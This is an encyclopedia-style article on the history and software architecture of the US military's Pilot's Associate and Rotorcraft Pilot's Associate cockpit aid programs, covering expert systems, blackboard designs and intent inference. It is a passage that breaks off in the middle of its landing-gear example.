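# The Pilot's Associate, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate and early cockpit tasking aids

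## Cockpit overload and the two programs that addressed it

The Pilot's Associate (PA) and the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate (RPA) were American military research programs that built experimental software assistants for combat aircrews. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the US Air Force ran the PA from 1986 for single-seat fighters. The US Army ran the RPA in the 1990s for attack and scout helicopters, which carry two pilots. Engineers in each program linked several pieces of software into an "associate system" that tracked the mission and the state of the aircraft, inferred what the crew was trying to do, and then rearranged the displays, suggested plans or took over some tasks. The PA ran in simulators and the RPA eventually flew on a modified Apache, but neither entered service.

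### Too much information in too little time

Each generation of fighter had added sensors, displays and electronics, which gave the pilot more to read, set or check. In *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems Technology*, a review written at an Air Force medical research laboratory, Martin (1986) called this a serious problem of information overload and expected it to get worse. Pilots had once mainly controlled an airframe, but now they managed a collection of complex systems, and in a single-seat aircraft they did so while flying.

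John Retelle, DARPA's manager for the PA, gave two examples of cockpit overload in an October 1985 talk published in the Transportation Research Board's *Artificial Intelligence and the Air Traffic Control System* (1986). In the first, a pilot is flying at 200 feet at night when a radar aircraft calls with an order to avoid the valley ahead and use another. Fighter pilots planned their routes carefully before takeoff, but nobody can plan a new one on a kneeboard in those conditions. In the second, worse case, the engine is on fire, several unidentified radars are tracking the aircraft, a controller wants it somewhere else and two missiles have locked on. Even if every warning device works perfectly, the pilot still has to decide which one to attend to first. Retelle added that the enemy would make some of the incoming information false or ambiguous, and that many pilots had never been in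 combat.

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) had already described the same problem among crews of aircraft, tanks and ships. Noise, vibration and violent maneuvers made it harder to think, and the computers of the day gave limited help. Their displays were so inefficient that a person might not absorb an answer in time even when the computer had it, and their programs could not handle events that the programmers had not foreseen. It gave the example of a radar built to track aircraft automatically through any maneuver. Opposing pilots began to approach in groups of four and split in four directions as they came over the horizon, and the radar jittered around the center of the group until it lost all of them. The fix was logically simple, but forces in the field could not program it into the radar. Programmers at home had to write and test new software and send it to the radar sites, which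 took several days even as a crash effort.

A second crew member eased the problem in helicopters but did not remove it. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999, written with Matthew Hannen of Boeing) describes a battlefield with so many possible threats that the crew needed constant and complete awareness of its surroundings. Sensors could not detect some of those threats, such as small-arms fire. Bruce Tenney, who directed the RPA for the Army, said in a 1995 interview that the Army was good at generating information for the pilot, but that there was "a very fundamental limit on this guy's ability to absorb that much information" (quoted in Miller and Dorneich, 2006, *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition*).

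Most of the people who described the problem were also working on programs to solve it, and they argued more from scenarios and the growing number of instruments than from measurements of crews. However, engineers and aircrew outside the United States also recognized the problem. Wright Laboratory's *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1992) records that delegates from several European countries and the United States, meeting in Ingolstadt, Germany, in 1990, treated information overload as a common problem. One British Tornado pilot arrived skeptical but left persuaded that a computer could be useful for a fairly modest task, guiding the aircraft safely home when it was short of fuel after a strike.

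### Early aids in simulated cockpits

Attempts to share the pilot's decisions with a computer began well before the PA. In the early 1970s the Air Force's Avionics Laboratory paid a group at the University of Illinois to show that a program could help in flight. *Computer-Aided Decision-Making for Flight Operations* (Chien, Davis and colleagues, 1975) describes the first working version, which the group demonstrated on February 6, 1975.

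The group simulated a single-seat, twin-engine fighter with a deliberately simple fuel system of two tanks, four valves and five pumps. On a human observer's instructions, a program called the Gremlin could jam a pump or a valve, set an engine on fire or put the fire out. The decision-making program then had to detect the failure, choose a correction and check whether it had worked. When several things failed together, it handled the most critical first and tried to avoid repairs that competed for the same equipment. Another program monitored the pilot's stick and thrust levers so that the computer could recognize the pilot's actions and coordinate with them. The later associate programs devoted much of their effort to this function.

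The simulation was far from combat conditions. The aircraft could only cruise, below 10,000 feet and at less than 0.8 times the speed of sound, and Chien and colleagues called their model a first-order approximation. They still found that the Gremlin and a side task together were more than enough to occupy the pilot. The work continued for civil aviation, and in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Error Prevention*, Chien, Brew and colleagues (1980) reported to the Federal Aviation Administration on a cockpit monitoring and diagnosis system.

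Miller and Dorneich credit John Reising, an engineering psychologist at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, with the associate idea, based on work he published in 1978. They describe the idea as a system that would aid the pilot intelligently but semi-autonomously. The Illinois program was already correcting faults and monitoring the pilot three years earlier, so the credit fits best if it refers to the broader idea of a computer partner in the whole job of flying and fighting.

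The Ingolstadt editors traced enthusiasm for this idea to the film *Star Wars*, in which the small robot R2-D2 flies as a fighter pilot's crewmate. A real robot would have weighed too much, so designers turned to reproducing its intelligence and began to speak of an "electronic crewmember" or a "black box back seater". Moss and Reising (1985), in *Cockpit Automation*, argued that such a crew member and the pilot could work as a team. They asked when a pilot would trust its decisions and when the pilot would turn it off, and they proposed "prime directives", or basic operating rules for the machine. When Air Force representatives presented the idea in London and Swansea in April 1987, people at both meetings asked whether the pilot would always be in charge and why anyone would still need a pilot.

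### What designers hoped expert systems would do

In the 1980s, expert systems made an electronic crew member seem feasible. An expert system is a program that reasons with rules and facts obtained from human specialists. Its builders interview the specialists and write what they know as rules of the form "if this and this are true, then conclude or do that". A separate part of the program, the inference engine, selects the rules that apply to each case.

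Martin explained the method through MYCIN, a medical program that diagnosed infections. MYCIN used backward chaining. It started from a possible conclusion, looked for rules that would establish it, and asked the doctor for the facts those rules required. A doctor who wondered why MYCIN had asked a question could type "why" to see the rule it was pursuing. Other programs used forward chaining, which starts from the known facts and applies whichever rules fit them, so the questions can seem disconnected. Martin thought that pilots would insist on explanations and that cockpit designers would therefore prefer backward chaining.

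Cockpit prototypes already existed. Martin described one, published by Anderson and colleagues in 1984, that handled emergencies in a simulated F-16. If the aircraft lost its canopy, the program could slow it to 180 knots, lower the pilot's seat, set the breathing oxygen to 100 percent and, depending on how critical the fuel was, extend the flaps. A trained pilot knows these steps, but the program would be useful because it could do them at once while the pilot dealt with the wind and noise.

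The record of expert systems in other fields was promising but thin. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to configure every VAX computer it sold. Over 85 percent of some 3,000 orders in one three-month period were flawless, and the company reportedly saved about $18 million a year. INTERNIST, a medical program, correctly diagnosed 25 of 43 difficult cases, compared with 28 for the treating doctors and 35 for the experts who wrote up the cases. But only nine of the 179 expert systems in a 1985 catalog that Martin tabulated were commercial products, and about four in five were research or demonstration prototypes. The best-known successes also involved computer orders and hospital patients, which allow far more time for an answer than a pilot has when a missile is approaching.

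DARPA's planners expected expert systems to solve the radar problem in particular. An expert system kept its knowledge as separate rules that people could read and change quickly, whereas an ordinary program's logic was buried in its code. At the Transportation Research Board workshop, Robert Brown of NASA's Johnson Space Center was more guarded, although his own group had built a successful expert system. It used about 100 rules to monitor the space shuttle's navigation from the ground, and it handled data four to eight times faster than human controllers. But Brown warned that expert systems have no common sense and fail abruptly at the edge of what they know, giving "very, very idiotic answers". He also said that little was known about how to verify them, and NASA intended to use its own only as a consultant. The two views are compatible. Rules that people can edit quickly help an air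 force recover after an enemy surprises it, but the risk remains for the first pilot who meets a situation the rules don't cover.

### Associates, assistants and autopilots

According to Miller and Dorneich, the designers chose the word "associate" to name a particular relation between person and machine, as distinct from others such as "drone", "assistant" and "coach". The machine would be highly competent and have some authority to begin actions or even interrupt the human, while both worked toward the same goals.

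Miller gave the definition that later writers on the programs used most directly. An associate system is a collection of intelligent aids that together behave like a capable human and can perform roughly the same breadth of activities as a human expert in the field. It takes the initiative when necessary but generally follows the human's lead. It also keeps track of everything going on so that its actions fit together. In an earlier definition, from 1994, Miller and Victor Riley stressed rank, calling the computer "subordinate but semi-autonomous". They also required its abilities to cover a full task domain, meaning the whole job.

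A conventional autopilot fails this test on both breadth and understanding. It holds a heading or an altitude very well but has no representation of why the pilot wants it. *The Crew Assistant Military Aircraft CAMA*, a paper on another cockpit aid, drew the same distinction in terms of human behavior. According to the paper, conventional automation can do nearly all of the practiced, almost reflexive part of flying, but only some of the work that follows rules, and little more than planning calculations where the crew has to reason from knowledge. A "cognitive" system would also assess the crew's current goals for itself.

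An assistant can be much more capable than an autopilot and still fall short of an associate. The RPA helicopter carried advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment, all of which Miller classed as "assistant or slave systems". Each item served a single function, made no explicit reference to the crew's goals and had little ability to act by itself. A targeting aid of this kind would keep offering targets after the crew had decided to withdraw. The associate software had to link such devices to a model of the crew's tasks so that they would adapt when the crew's goals changed.

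Full automation differs from an associate in that the machine needs no human lead. An associate's actions were always to serve the operator's goals, and the operator was to authorize them wherever feasible, whether before the mission, just before the action or at some other point in flight. Retelle told the 1985 workshop that DARPA did not intend to replace the pilot, who would remain free to accept or reject the computer's advice. The distinction was less firm in practice. In the same talk, Retelle expected some responses to incoming missiles to be partly or fully automatic because they had to come so fast. The promise to keep the pilot also did not cover a second crew member. At Ingolstadt five years later, Reising and Terry Emerson wrote that an electronic crew member might eventually replace a human one, and that the current focus was on two-person fighter and attack aircraft.

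### The Pilot's Associate, 1983 to 1991

DARPA proposed the PA partly to help win funding from Congress. In 1983 the agency was preparing the Strategic Computing Initiative, a large research program on artificial intelligence, computer design and microchips. According to the Good Science Project's history of the initiative's applications, Robert Kahn, who headed DARPA's computing office, wanted to advance the technology broadly and thought it foolish to name its products ahead of time. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, believed Congress would pay only for things it could picture. Cooper prevailed, and Clinton Kelly of DARPA helped outline three military applications: a self-driving land vehicle, a battle management system for naval commanders and an associate for pilots.

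The October 1983 plan estimated that the whole initiative would cost about $600 million over five years, and DARPA had spent over $1 billion by 1993, according to War on the Rocks. The three applications dominated the public case for the program but accounted for only $48 million of the $295 million planned for fiscal years 1984 to 1986, about a sixth. Their funding was to increase rapidly later in the decade. DARPA wanted the applications to "pull" the research along by requiring capabilities that did not yet exist.

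The PA therefore had two purposes from the start. *The Pilot's Associate* (Rouse and Hummel, 1987) lists among the program's objectives a setting for testing speech processing, knowledge-based systems and parallel computers and guiding their development. The Air Force, whose Wright-Patterson laboratories managed the program jointly with DARPA, wanted to know whether intelligent software could make fighters built after 1995 more effective and more likely to survive. The program could succeed as DARPA's technology test without producing anything the Air Force could install. *Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991), the main account by the Air Force officers who ran the work, describes the joint effort as building a cooperative, knowledge-based system to help pilots make decisions.

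The description in the original plan was vague, so DARPA first paid for feasibility studies by the research company Perceptronics and other contractors. The contractors concluded that five expert systems could share the work, one each for the aircraft, the outside situation, the mission, tactics and the pilot. Two large technical risks remained. The system would probably need a computer about ten times as powerful as those available and small enough for a cockpit, and it would need to recognize at least 50 or so spoken words through cockpit noise. DARPA counted on the rest of Strategic Computing to supply the computer and the speech recognition.

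Sources date the program's start to either 1985 or 1986, largely because they define the start differently. The Ingolstadt editors dated its establishment to 1985, and in October of that year Retelle said that DARPA had received proposals and that the competition was still open. Banks and Lizza put the beginning in February 1986, when the main work started. Retelle's schedule called for three years of laboratory development through 1988, then two years in which the contractors would move their software to parallel computers and test it in full mission simulators.

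DARPA and the Air Force chose two teams to work in parallel. Lockheed led the air-to-air combat team, with eight companies and university groups under its contract, and McDonnell Aircraft led a team of three companies working on attacks against ground targets. *Artificial Intelligence Became Reality* (David S., 2013), a company blog post by Lockheed's technical lead, recalls an early meeting full of specialists in expert systems and pilot interfaces. When someone asked who would integrate their work into one system, nobody answered. David S., who was not yet technical lead, then suggested that Lockheed should do it as the prime contractor. Six years of work followed, and by 1991 both teams had completed a simulated full-mission demonstration.

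The PA's cost is harder to establish. The Good Science Project reports that DARPA awarded Lockheed $13.2 million and McDonnell $8.8 million, and that each company agreed to cover 50 percent of the development costs because it hoped for an advantage in the coming competition to build the Advanced Tactical Fighter. Miller and Dorneich value the two awards at about $40 million each. Cost sharing alone does not explain the difference, because if DARPA's awards covered half the costs, the contracts came to about $26 million and $18 million, or $44 million together. The larger figure may include later phases and other Air Force money, or it may be a total for both teams that somebody later misread as the amount for each. Neither source gives a breakdown.

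### The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, to 1999

Interest in a helicopter version arose early in the fighter program. *Rotorcraft Applications of DARPA's Pilot's Associate* (Merkel, 1987), presented at a helicopter avionics conference in October 1987, described how the PA's technologies might carry over to helicopters and called the result the "Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate".

The Army took up the idea in the 1990s through its Aviation Applied Technology Directorate at Fort Eustis, Virginia. McDonnell Douglas won the contract, which passed to Boeing when the two companies merged. Honeywell and Boeing engineers worked together on the Cockpit Information Manager, the part of the system that inferred the crew's intent and arranged the displays. The Army wanted the crew to be able to attend to all the relevant information at any moment, and only that information, without a heavier workload or a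 poorer grasp of the situation. Unlike the sponsors of the PA, the Army planned from the beginning to demonstrate the system in flight.

Accounts of the RPA's cost agree much more closely. Miller described a five-year research contract worth $80 million, and Miller and Dorneich give a figure of nearly $80 million. The RPA was the Army's largest research and development program for much of its duration.

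The date of the award is less certain. Miller and Dorneich give 1995, but the Army's contract number points to 1993, which is more likely. A helicopter magazine published an "update" on the RPA in spring 1995 and already called it the Army's largest science and technology program, which would be odd for a contract only weeks or months old. Five years from 1993 would have ended in 1998, but Miller expected the flight demonstrations to begin in July of that year, and the program finished in 1999 after a twelve-month series of flights in a modified Longbow Apache.

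## How the associates were built from cooperating programs

The feasibility studies for the PA had proposed five expert systems, and the program kept that division. Banks and Lizza described two of the subsystems as assessors. Situation assessment covered the world outside the aircraft, and system status covered the aircraft itself. Two more were planners. The tactics planner responded to immediate threats, and the mission planner handled the effects of those threats on the plan from the pilot's briefing. The pilot-vehicle interface connected these four programs to the pilot. At the Transportation Research Board workshop, Retelle compared the arrangement to a surrogate crew, with rules drawn from the work of people such as a copilot, a flight engineer or an electronic warfare officer.

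Carl Lizza, Sheila Banks and Michael Whelan of the Air Force's Wright Laboratory described McDonnell's ground-attack version in a paper in AGARD's *Machine Intelligence for Aerospace Electronic Systems* (1991), the proceedings of a NATO symposium in Lisbon. McDonnell's programs changed greatly between the demonstrations of February 1989 and October 1990, and some were still underdeveloped by then.

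### The five subsystems of the Pilot's Associate

Situation assessment took in sensor readings and stored information about known threats. Retelle described its job as answering a fighter pilot's questions: who is out there, what do they intend, and which of them will kill me first? In 1989 McDonnell's program covered only threats on the ground. For each missile site, it inferred whether the radar was searching or tracking, how soon the aircraft would come within range, and when the site could first shoot. It then ranked the sites. It also supplied a danger map, a flat grid for an altitude of 200 feet. The value at each point combined the lethality of the known sites with whether they had a clear line of sight to that point. Another routine found where a planned route crossed a threat's area. The mission planner used these results to search for routes. The 1989 map took several minutes to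 compute, so the engineers had to prepare it before the simulation began. The 1990 program updated the map during the mission and also sent requests for observations to a separate sensor manager.

System status received readings from the engines, fuel system, flight controls and weapons. Pilots had a flight manual for faults, but Retelle said they often found it hard to judge trends that would affect the mission later. McDonnell's program monitored only fuel in 1989. By 1990 it had simple models of seven resources: navigation, fuel, flight performance, sensors, weapons, countermeasures and the aircraft's signature (its visibility to enemy sensors). It marked each one as available or failed and alerted the rest of the system when a failure undermined the current plan. The designers had also intended it to help the pilot remedy failures, and the AGARD paper described the 1990 program as still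 a skeleton of the original idea.

The mission planner took in the briefed mission, the danger map and the state of the aircraft, and it produced a route. It used an algorithm called A*, which explores the most promising partial routes first. For each point *n* that a route might pass through, A* computes

*f(n) = g(n) + h(n)*

where *g(n)* is the cost of getting to that point and *h(n)* is an estimate of the cost of getting from there to the destination. The algorithm then extends the route with the lowest total. In McDonnell's planner, danger was part of the cost, so a longer route behind a ridge could beat a short one past a missile site. A coarse search chose a few waypoints, and a finer search worked out the path between them. The planner then assigned fuel and speed to each part of the route so that the aircraft would arrive over the target at a fixed time. During the flight it compared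 the aircraft's actual fuel, speed and position with the plan.

The tactics planner handled threats that needed an immediate response. McDonnell combined it with the mission planner. In 1989 it decided only whether to avoid or evade an unknown missile site when one appeared, based mainly on distance. To avoid the site, the mission planner could rework the whole route to the target and back, whereas to evade it, the planner replaced only the stretch in danger. By 1990 the program also had templates for standard ways of delivering weapons, including tactics for two aircraft together, which it adapted to the situation. A countermeasure routine could plan a series of maneuvers and mark where the aircraft should jam a radar or release decoys.

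The pilot-vehicle interface received the other programs' results and monitored the pilot's actions. *Assessing the Impact of Modeling Limits on Intelligent Systems*, a NASA report by Rouse and Hammer from the company Search Technology, describes two ways the interface chose what to display. For significant events, such as a compressor stall, it used small programs called message experts, rarely longer than fifty lines of code, which each checked the state of the aircraft, the pilot and the surroundings before choosing a display. It also tracked the active plans and displayed the information needed to carry them out. The interface passed its interpretation of the pilot's actions back to the rest of the system so that the planners could work toward the pilot's current goals.

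### The blackboard

Pomeroy and Irving, two General Electric engineers, described a version of system status that kept the pilot aware of faults and the options for coping with them in *A blackboard approach for diagnosis in Pilot's Associate* (1990). They organized it around a blackboard, a shared store of data that several specialized programs can read and change. The name comes from an analogy with experts working on a problem by writing on the same board. Each program, or "knowledge source", has a condition that determines when it can contribute and a set of rules for what to add. A scheduler chooses which eligible program runs next.

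This arrangement suits diagnosis because the evidence can arrive in any order. Low pressure in a fuel line, for example, could mean a dead pump, a closed valve, a leak or a bad sensor. A program that monitors pumps might write on the blackboard that the pump is drawing normal power. Another might add that the tank is no longer emptying, which makes a leak from that tank unlikely. A third could then combine the two entries into a hypothesis that the valve is shut. No program needs to call the others or rely on how they work, so engineers can add a program for a new kind of fault without rewriting the existing ones.

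McDonnell used the same idea on a larger scale, with a blackboard that all the subsystems shared. The original design was for a future computer with many processors and one common memory. The engineers had no such machine, so they imitated it with a MicroVAX and six Explorers, which were computers specialized for artificial intelligence programs. After each step of the flight simulation, every subsystem did its work and sent its changes to all the others before the next step could begin. The copying and waiting made the system extremely slow.

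At a demonstration in June 1988, fully integrated software supported only one of the six planned mission segments. McDonnell then gave the subsystems their own local blackboards and let them update the global one whenever they had results. It also replaced many tiny rules with larger blocks of knowledge. By 1990 each block had urgency and importance ratings, which the scheduler used to decide what to run first. The engineers also wrote more of the system as ordinary procedures, including the route search. The AGARD paper describes this as a change in the whole program's philosophy, from exploring what artificial intelligence could do to using whichever technique produced the required behavior. The PA therefore ended its first phase as a mixture of expert systems and conventional software.

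### A stuck fuel valve

This hypothetical case, which combines functions from the General Electric and McDonnell designs, shows how the five subsystems worked together. A fighter is flying to a ground target when a valve sticks shut and traps 2,000 pounds of fuel in one tank.

System status detects that the tank has stopped emptying and identifies the valve as the cause. The fuel gauge may still show enough fuel, but the program subtracts the trapped fuel from what the engines can use. It reports the fault to the pilot-vehicle interface and informs the mission planner that the plan relies on a false assumption about fuel.

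The mission planner compares the usable fuel with the amount the rest of the route requires and finds that the aircraft cannot complete the mission and get home. It searches for a shorter route. Situation assessment does not deal with the valve, but its danger map now matters more, because the original route may have been longer to avoid missile sites. The planner finds a shortcut that passes near the edge of one site's range and sets a speed that saves fuel.

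A few minutes later, another missile radar comes on close to the new route. Situation assessment estimates when the site could shoot, and the tactics planner has to choose between a wide detour and a brief evasive maneuver. The fuel limit from system status may rule out the detour. The pilot-vehicle interface then has to present the valve fault, the proposed route and the new threat in a sensible order. If the pilot accepts the route, it becomes an active plan and the displays change to support it. If the pilot turns toward a different airfield instead, the interface has to recognize the new goal and let the planners start again.

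McDonnell had built only parts of this sequence. Its 1989 software could detect when fuel or speed no longer matched the plan, but the engineers had not yet written the code to replan in response. The 1990 version could replan only the attack on the target, because the demonstration did not require replanning the whole mission.

### Conflicting advice

Before the contractors began work, Retelle had seen that these programs would be difficult to coordinate. In 1985 he asked where the expert systems would keep their data, how they would control the exchange of information and, when several emergencies happened together, "Who gets to the pilot first?" He called this a research and development challenge.

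The programs could also give conflicting advice, because each had its own objective and its advice could be correct only by that standard. In the fuel-valve case, the mission planner would recommend flying at an economical speed to save fuel, while the tactics planner might recommend dropping behind a ridge and accelerating, which would burn more. A pilot who received both recommendations would have to work out a compromise alone, just when the associate was supposed to reduce the workload. Ranking the messages by urgency would not help much if both were urgent.

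The designers relied on a common model of plans and goals. Levi, Shalin and Perschbacher (1990), in *Learning Plans for an Intelligent Assistant by Observing User Behavior*, called a representation of actions and goals that the user and the machine share "a critical requirement". In the design that Rouse and Hammer described, a plan could become active when the pilot accepted a planner's proposal or when the interface inferred the plan from the pilot's actions. Either way, it entered the same network of plans and goals, called the plan-goal graph. Some links in the graph marked pairs of plans as incompatible. For example, a normal landing and a landing with limited thrust excluded each other, so the system could not treat both as active and display information for both.

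McDonnell's 1990 version used a network of tasks for the same purpose. Each task came with rules for deciding when it was appropriate, how to carry it out, how to monitor it and what to do if something went wrong. Large tasks were divided into smaller ones, down to single actions by the pilot or the computer. If an event disrupted a task, the system raised an "exception". The task handled the exception if it could, and otherwise passed it up to the larger task it belonged to. If an exception reached the top, a goal of the whole system had failed, and a program called the System Executive took over. It could change the subsystems' deadlines or priorities, request a rougher but faster answer, or redirect an assessor to something else.

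In the fuel-valve case, the proposal to accelerate would violate the fuel assumption in the mission plan, so the conflict would show up in the network before it reached the pilot as two separate recommendations. But the network could detect a conflict only if an engineer had written down the relevant assumption or exclusion. Somebody also had to decide how much saving fuel mattered compared with avoiding the missile, and the right answer could change within seconds.

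A shared model also made every subsystem depend on the same inference about the pilot's intentions. If that inference was wrong, the planners could produce consistent plans for a goal the pilot had dropped. When a French delegate in Lisbon asked about pilots' creativity, the Air Force speaker replied that the computer should recognize when it was lost and stay unobtrusive, giving what support it could, until it had caught up.

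### The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate

The RPA had two layers. The lower layer, the Advanced Mission Equipment Package (AMEP), held single-purpose equipment, such as sensors and targeting aids. The upper layer, the Cognitive Decision Aiding System (CDAS), was the associate software. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to provide smarts for helicopter program*, Lockheed Martin engineers in Owego, New York, worked under Boeing on software for the decision aids and for processing the controls and displays.

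Information entered the CDAS through a data fusion program. The helicopter's own sensors and messages from other units could report the same vehicle several times, and data fusion had to combine those reports into one accurate picture. External situation assessment then worked out what the picture meant for the mission, with separate programs for the battlefield and for targets. Internal situation assessment did the same for the health of the aircraft. Their results went to six planners, each of which offered suggestions in one area: routes, survivability, communications, sensors, attack or reconnaissance. The Cockpit Information Manager (CIM) was the interface between all of these programs and the two pilots.

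The programs shared two models that changed throughout the flight. The Context Model held the system's current estimates of the state of the aircraft and the world, such as the position of an enemy vehicle. The Task Network held its estimates of what the crew was doing and would do next. Miller explained that the network represented essentially every task the crew could perform in the aircraft and the alternative ways of performing it. Engineers prepared a version for each mission before takeoff. Each task had conditions that activated it and conditions that marked it as complete. Either the pilots' actions or events in the Context Model could satisfy these conditions.

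For example, a crew might be flying toward an area it had orders to scout, with the "ingress" task active. Data fusion then detects an unexpected enemy vehicle. The detection satisfies the activation condition for "actions on contact", a task not in the mission plan, and its subtasks become active: maneuver to avoid detection, scan with the sensors and send a report. If the crew then decides to fight, the attack task becomes active, with its own subtasks of choosing a position and weapons, engaging the target and assessing the damage. Whenever the set of active tasks changed, the CIM worked out a new cockpit arrangement. The CIM could also revise the network when the crew's behavior suggested a task that no sensor had triggered.

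The RPA kept the PA's basic sequence of assessing, planning and presenting, but it replaced the two broad planners with six specialized ones, probably because the helicopter had a wider range of duties. A scout has to find and report the enemy as well as survive and attack. Because the helicopter had a crew of two, the software also had to consider which pilot should do a task, or whether the computer should do it. Unlike earlier associates, the RPA had a small set of buttons that let the pilots see and correct the computer's inferences about their tasks.

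The Task Network was less novel, since McDonnell had already built its PA software around a similar network by 1990. The same parent company won the RPA contract, so the later design probably grew out of the earlier one. The network also suited Army aviation. Miller pointed out that the Army worked out its procedures exhaustively and trained pilots to follow them, so engineers could list most tasks in advance. A crew under fire also had no time to learn an unfamiliar display or wait for a computer to invent a response. Separating the AMEP from the CDAS let the Army test the same advanced helicopter with and without its associate.

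### Getting the knowledge from pilots

All of these designs needed a large amount of expert knowledge, and only some of it came from pilots. According to *Computer-aided fighter pilots* (Rouse, Geddes and Hammer, 1990), the PA also relied on human-factors specialists to decide how to display information, psychologists to set benchmarks for pilots' performance in combat, and engineers to supply operational data. McDonnell's team asked pilots to break a mission into activities and list the information each activity required. Those lists became the basis for choosing displays.

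Rouse and Hammer described how this worked for the pilot-vehicle interface. The engineers designed the structure of the knowledge base first, then had the experts fill in paper forms that fitted it. The resulting knowledge did not work well enough, so the engineers changed and reorganized it considerably, but they rarely checked the changes with the experts. Later, they often discussed a problem with an expert until they found the fault in the software, then kept only the correction and no record of what the expert had said. Rouse and Hammer thought an expert's original comments had insignificant value compared with a working knowledge base. However, this practice made it hard to tell which parts of the system represented a pilot's judgment and which represented an engineer's repair.

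Disagreements among pilots were a smaller problem than many people expected. Some pilots wanted a lot of information on the head-up display and others wanted very little, but neither group could say why. They also disagreed about details, such as whether a message about a distant threat should give its range or just say "out of range". The way engineers framed their questions caused more trouble. Pilots would give a number when asked at what range the computer should report that a single radar blip was really two aircraft, even though the correct answer depended on whether they were attacking the aircraft or being attacked by them. They usually answered the question as asked and did not point out that it was the wrong one.

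A rule could also work in most places and fail in others. An engineer might decide that lowering the landing gear makes sense only below a certain altitude, but that rule could fail at an airfield on a plateau. Distance from the runway would be a better test. Rouse and Hammer warned that pilots asked which measurement to use would not necessarily choose the best one.

They proposed to find such errors by showing a pilot the system's choices and tracing each disagreement backward. If the pilot rejected a display, the engineer would find the information requirement behind it, then the plan that had created the requirement, and so on back to the mistaken rule. They tried this with one retired Air Force pilot with 5,000 hours in military aircraft and concluded the method was useful. But the pilot already knew the mission, the displays and the PA very well, and a newcomer might have disagreed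 with different choices.

The RPA moved more of this work into a data capture tool. Before a mission, a designer used the tool to record what information each task required and which displays could provide it, along with the pilots' preferences for symbols, window positions and the division of tasks. The CIM read these entries from a database during the flight. Designers could therefore change a preference by editing the data, which is easier to do and to check than changing the program's rules.

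### Learning new plans automatically

A new tactic required changes in several parts of the PA. The tactics planner had to suggest it at the right time, and the pilot-vehicle interface had to recognize it and provide the right information. If engineers updated one program and forgot another, the subsystems would again be inconsistent. Honeywell, Lockheed, ISX, Search Technology and the universities of Illinois and Michigan worked on a way to automate some of these updates.

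*Learning Tactical Plans for Pilot Aiding* (Levi, Perschbacher and Shalin, 1989) described an early version that used explanation-based learning. This method can learn from a single example because it starts with a general theory of the subject. Suppose that a pilot in a simulator escapes from an enemy radar by turning at right angles to it. The program uses its theory of radar to explain the escape. This kind of radar detects targets by their speed toward or away from it, and the turn reduced that speed nearly to zero, so the radar lost the aircraft. The program then removes details that the explanation did not need, such as the date and the compass heading. This leaves a general plan for escaping from radars of that type and the conditions under which it should work. By 1990 the group had combined the method with a planning system called TWEAK.

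The learning program and the cockpit software needed knowledge in different forms. Perschbacher, Levi and Hoffman (1991), in *The importance of implicit and explicit knowledge in a pilot's associate system*, distinguished explicit knowledge, which engineers could acquire and maintain more easily, from implicit knowledge, which helped the PA meet its limits on speed and memory. An explicit version of the escape plan would include the reasons why it works, while an implicit version might contain only a quick test and the maneuver. The Air Force sponsored a ten-person-year research project on explicit knowledge, and the group found ways to translate it automatically into implicit form.

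The finished software, Learning Systems for Pilot Aiding, worked on the ground between missions. Levi, Perschbacher and colleagues (1992) reported in *An Explanation-Based-Learning Approach to Knowledge Compilation* that it partly automated the process of adding new information to the PA and passed relevant changes on to the other modules. They expected the approach to carry over easily to an associate for a helicopter pilot or a submarine commander. People still had to supply the theory behind the program's explanations. If a pilot's maneuver worked for a reason the theory did not include, the program could not explain the success, and an engineer would have to go back to the specialists.

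## How the computer inferred what the pilot was trying to do

A shared model of plans and goals was useful only while it matched what the pilot currently intended. According to Rouse and colleagues, the PA's designers wanted it to make recommendations without questioning the pilot during air combat. McCoy, a human-factors engineer at McDonnell Aircraft, also wanted to avoid such questions because a fighter pilot has little time and a heavy workload. Both the PA and the RPA therefore monitored how pilots used the controls and inferred their purpose.

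### The plan-goal graph

The PA stored the possible explanations of a pilot's behavior in its plan-goal graph, which Rouse and colleagues considered the key to the system's architecture. The bottom level of this network contains actions, which are single operations of a control, such as raising the landing gear. The next level contains plans, which are ways of achieving a goal, such as a normal landing. The goals above them are the results the pilot wants, such as having the aircraft safely on the ground. A goal can also belong to a larger plan, such as diverting to another airfield, so plans and goals can alternate for several levels.

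Each node can have attributes that record details. In Rouse and Hammer's examples, the node for a normal landing has an attribute for the destination airport, and a node for the range to an enemy aircraft has one for how precisely the pilot needs to know that range.

Three kinds of links connect the nodes. An interpretation link runs from an action to a plan that could explain it, or from a plan to a goal. An exclusion link marks two plans or goals as incompatible, such as a normal landing and a go-around (an abandoned landing followed by another try). An information-need link runs from a plan to the information it needs, such as an airport map and radio frequencies for a landing.

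A link usually has an if-then rule that determines when it applies. The rule can also change a node's attributes or create a new copy of the node. When the pilot did something, the program searched the graph from the bottom up:

1. It found the node for the pilot's action.
2. It tested the rules on the interpretation links leading up from that node against the current situation.
3. If a rule's conditions held, it moved up the link to a plan that was already active or could become active.
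4. If the plan was not yet active, it tested the links from that plan to a goal, then from the goal to a larger plan, and so on.
5. It stopped when it reached a plan or goal that was already active. The pilot's action then had an explanation, as a step toward something the pilot was already doing.

The plans that the search activated could then change the displays through their links to information needs. A separate error monitor handled actions that made no sense in the graph.

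Because the search ended at an active plan or goal, the program interpreted each action in the context of the flight so far. However, this depended on the system removing old plans promptly. If a goal the pilot had dropped was still active, the program could use it to explain the pilot's next action.

Exclusion links removed some old plans. When a go-around became active, for example, it deleted the normal landing. Rouse and Hammer thought this was not enough, because pilots also abandon plans by not continuing them. A pilot might prepare for an attack and then fly on without starting any plan that excludes it. The system needed another way to detect abandoned plans. If the existing search program had no suitable mechanism, engineers would have to change its code as well as the rules.

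### The landing-gear example

Rouse and Hammer illustrated the method with a small graph for the landing gear. The program receives the gear position the pilot has commanded, the actual position and the lock indicators. It also receives readings from the engines and from the hydraulic system that moves the gear, along with the aircraft's position relative to the runway. If the hydraulics fail, the pilot can use a bottle of compressed air to blow the gear down.

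Raising the gear has four possible explanations in this graph. Rouse and Hammer gave the condition for a gear-up landing, and the other conditions in this table follow from their descriptions of the plans.

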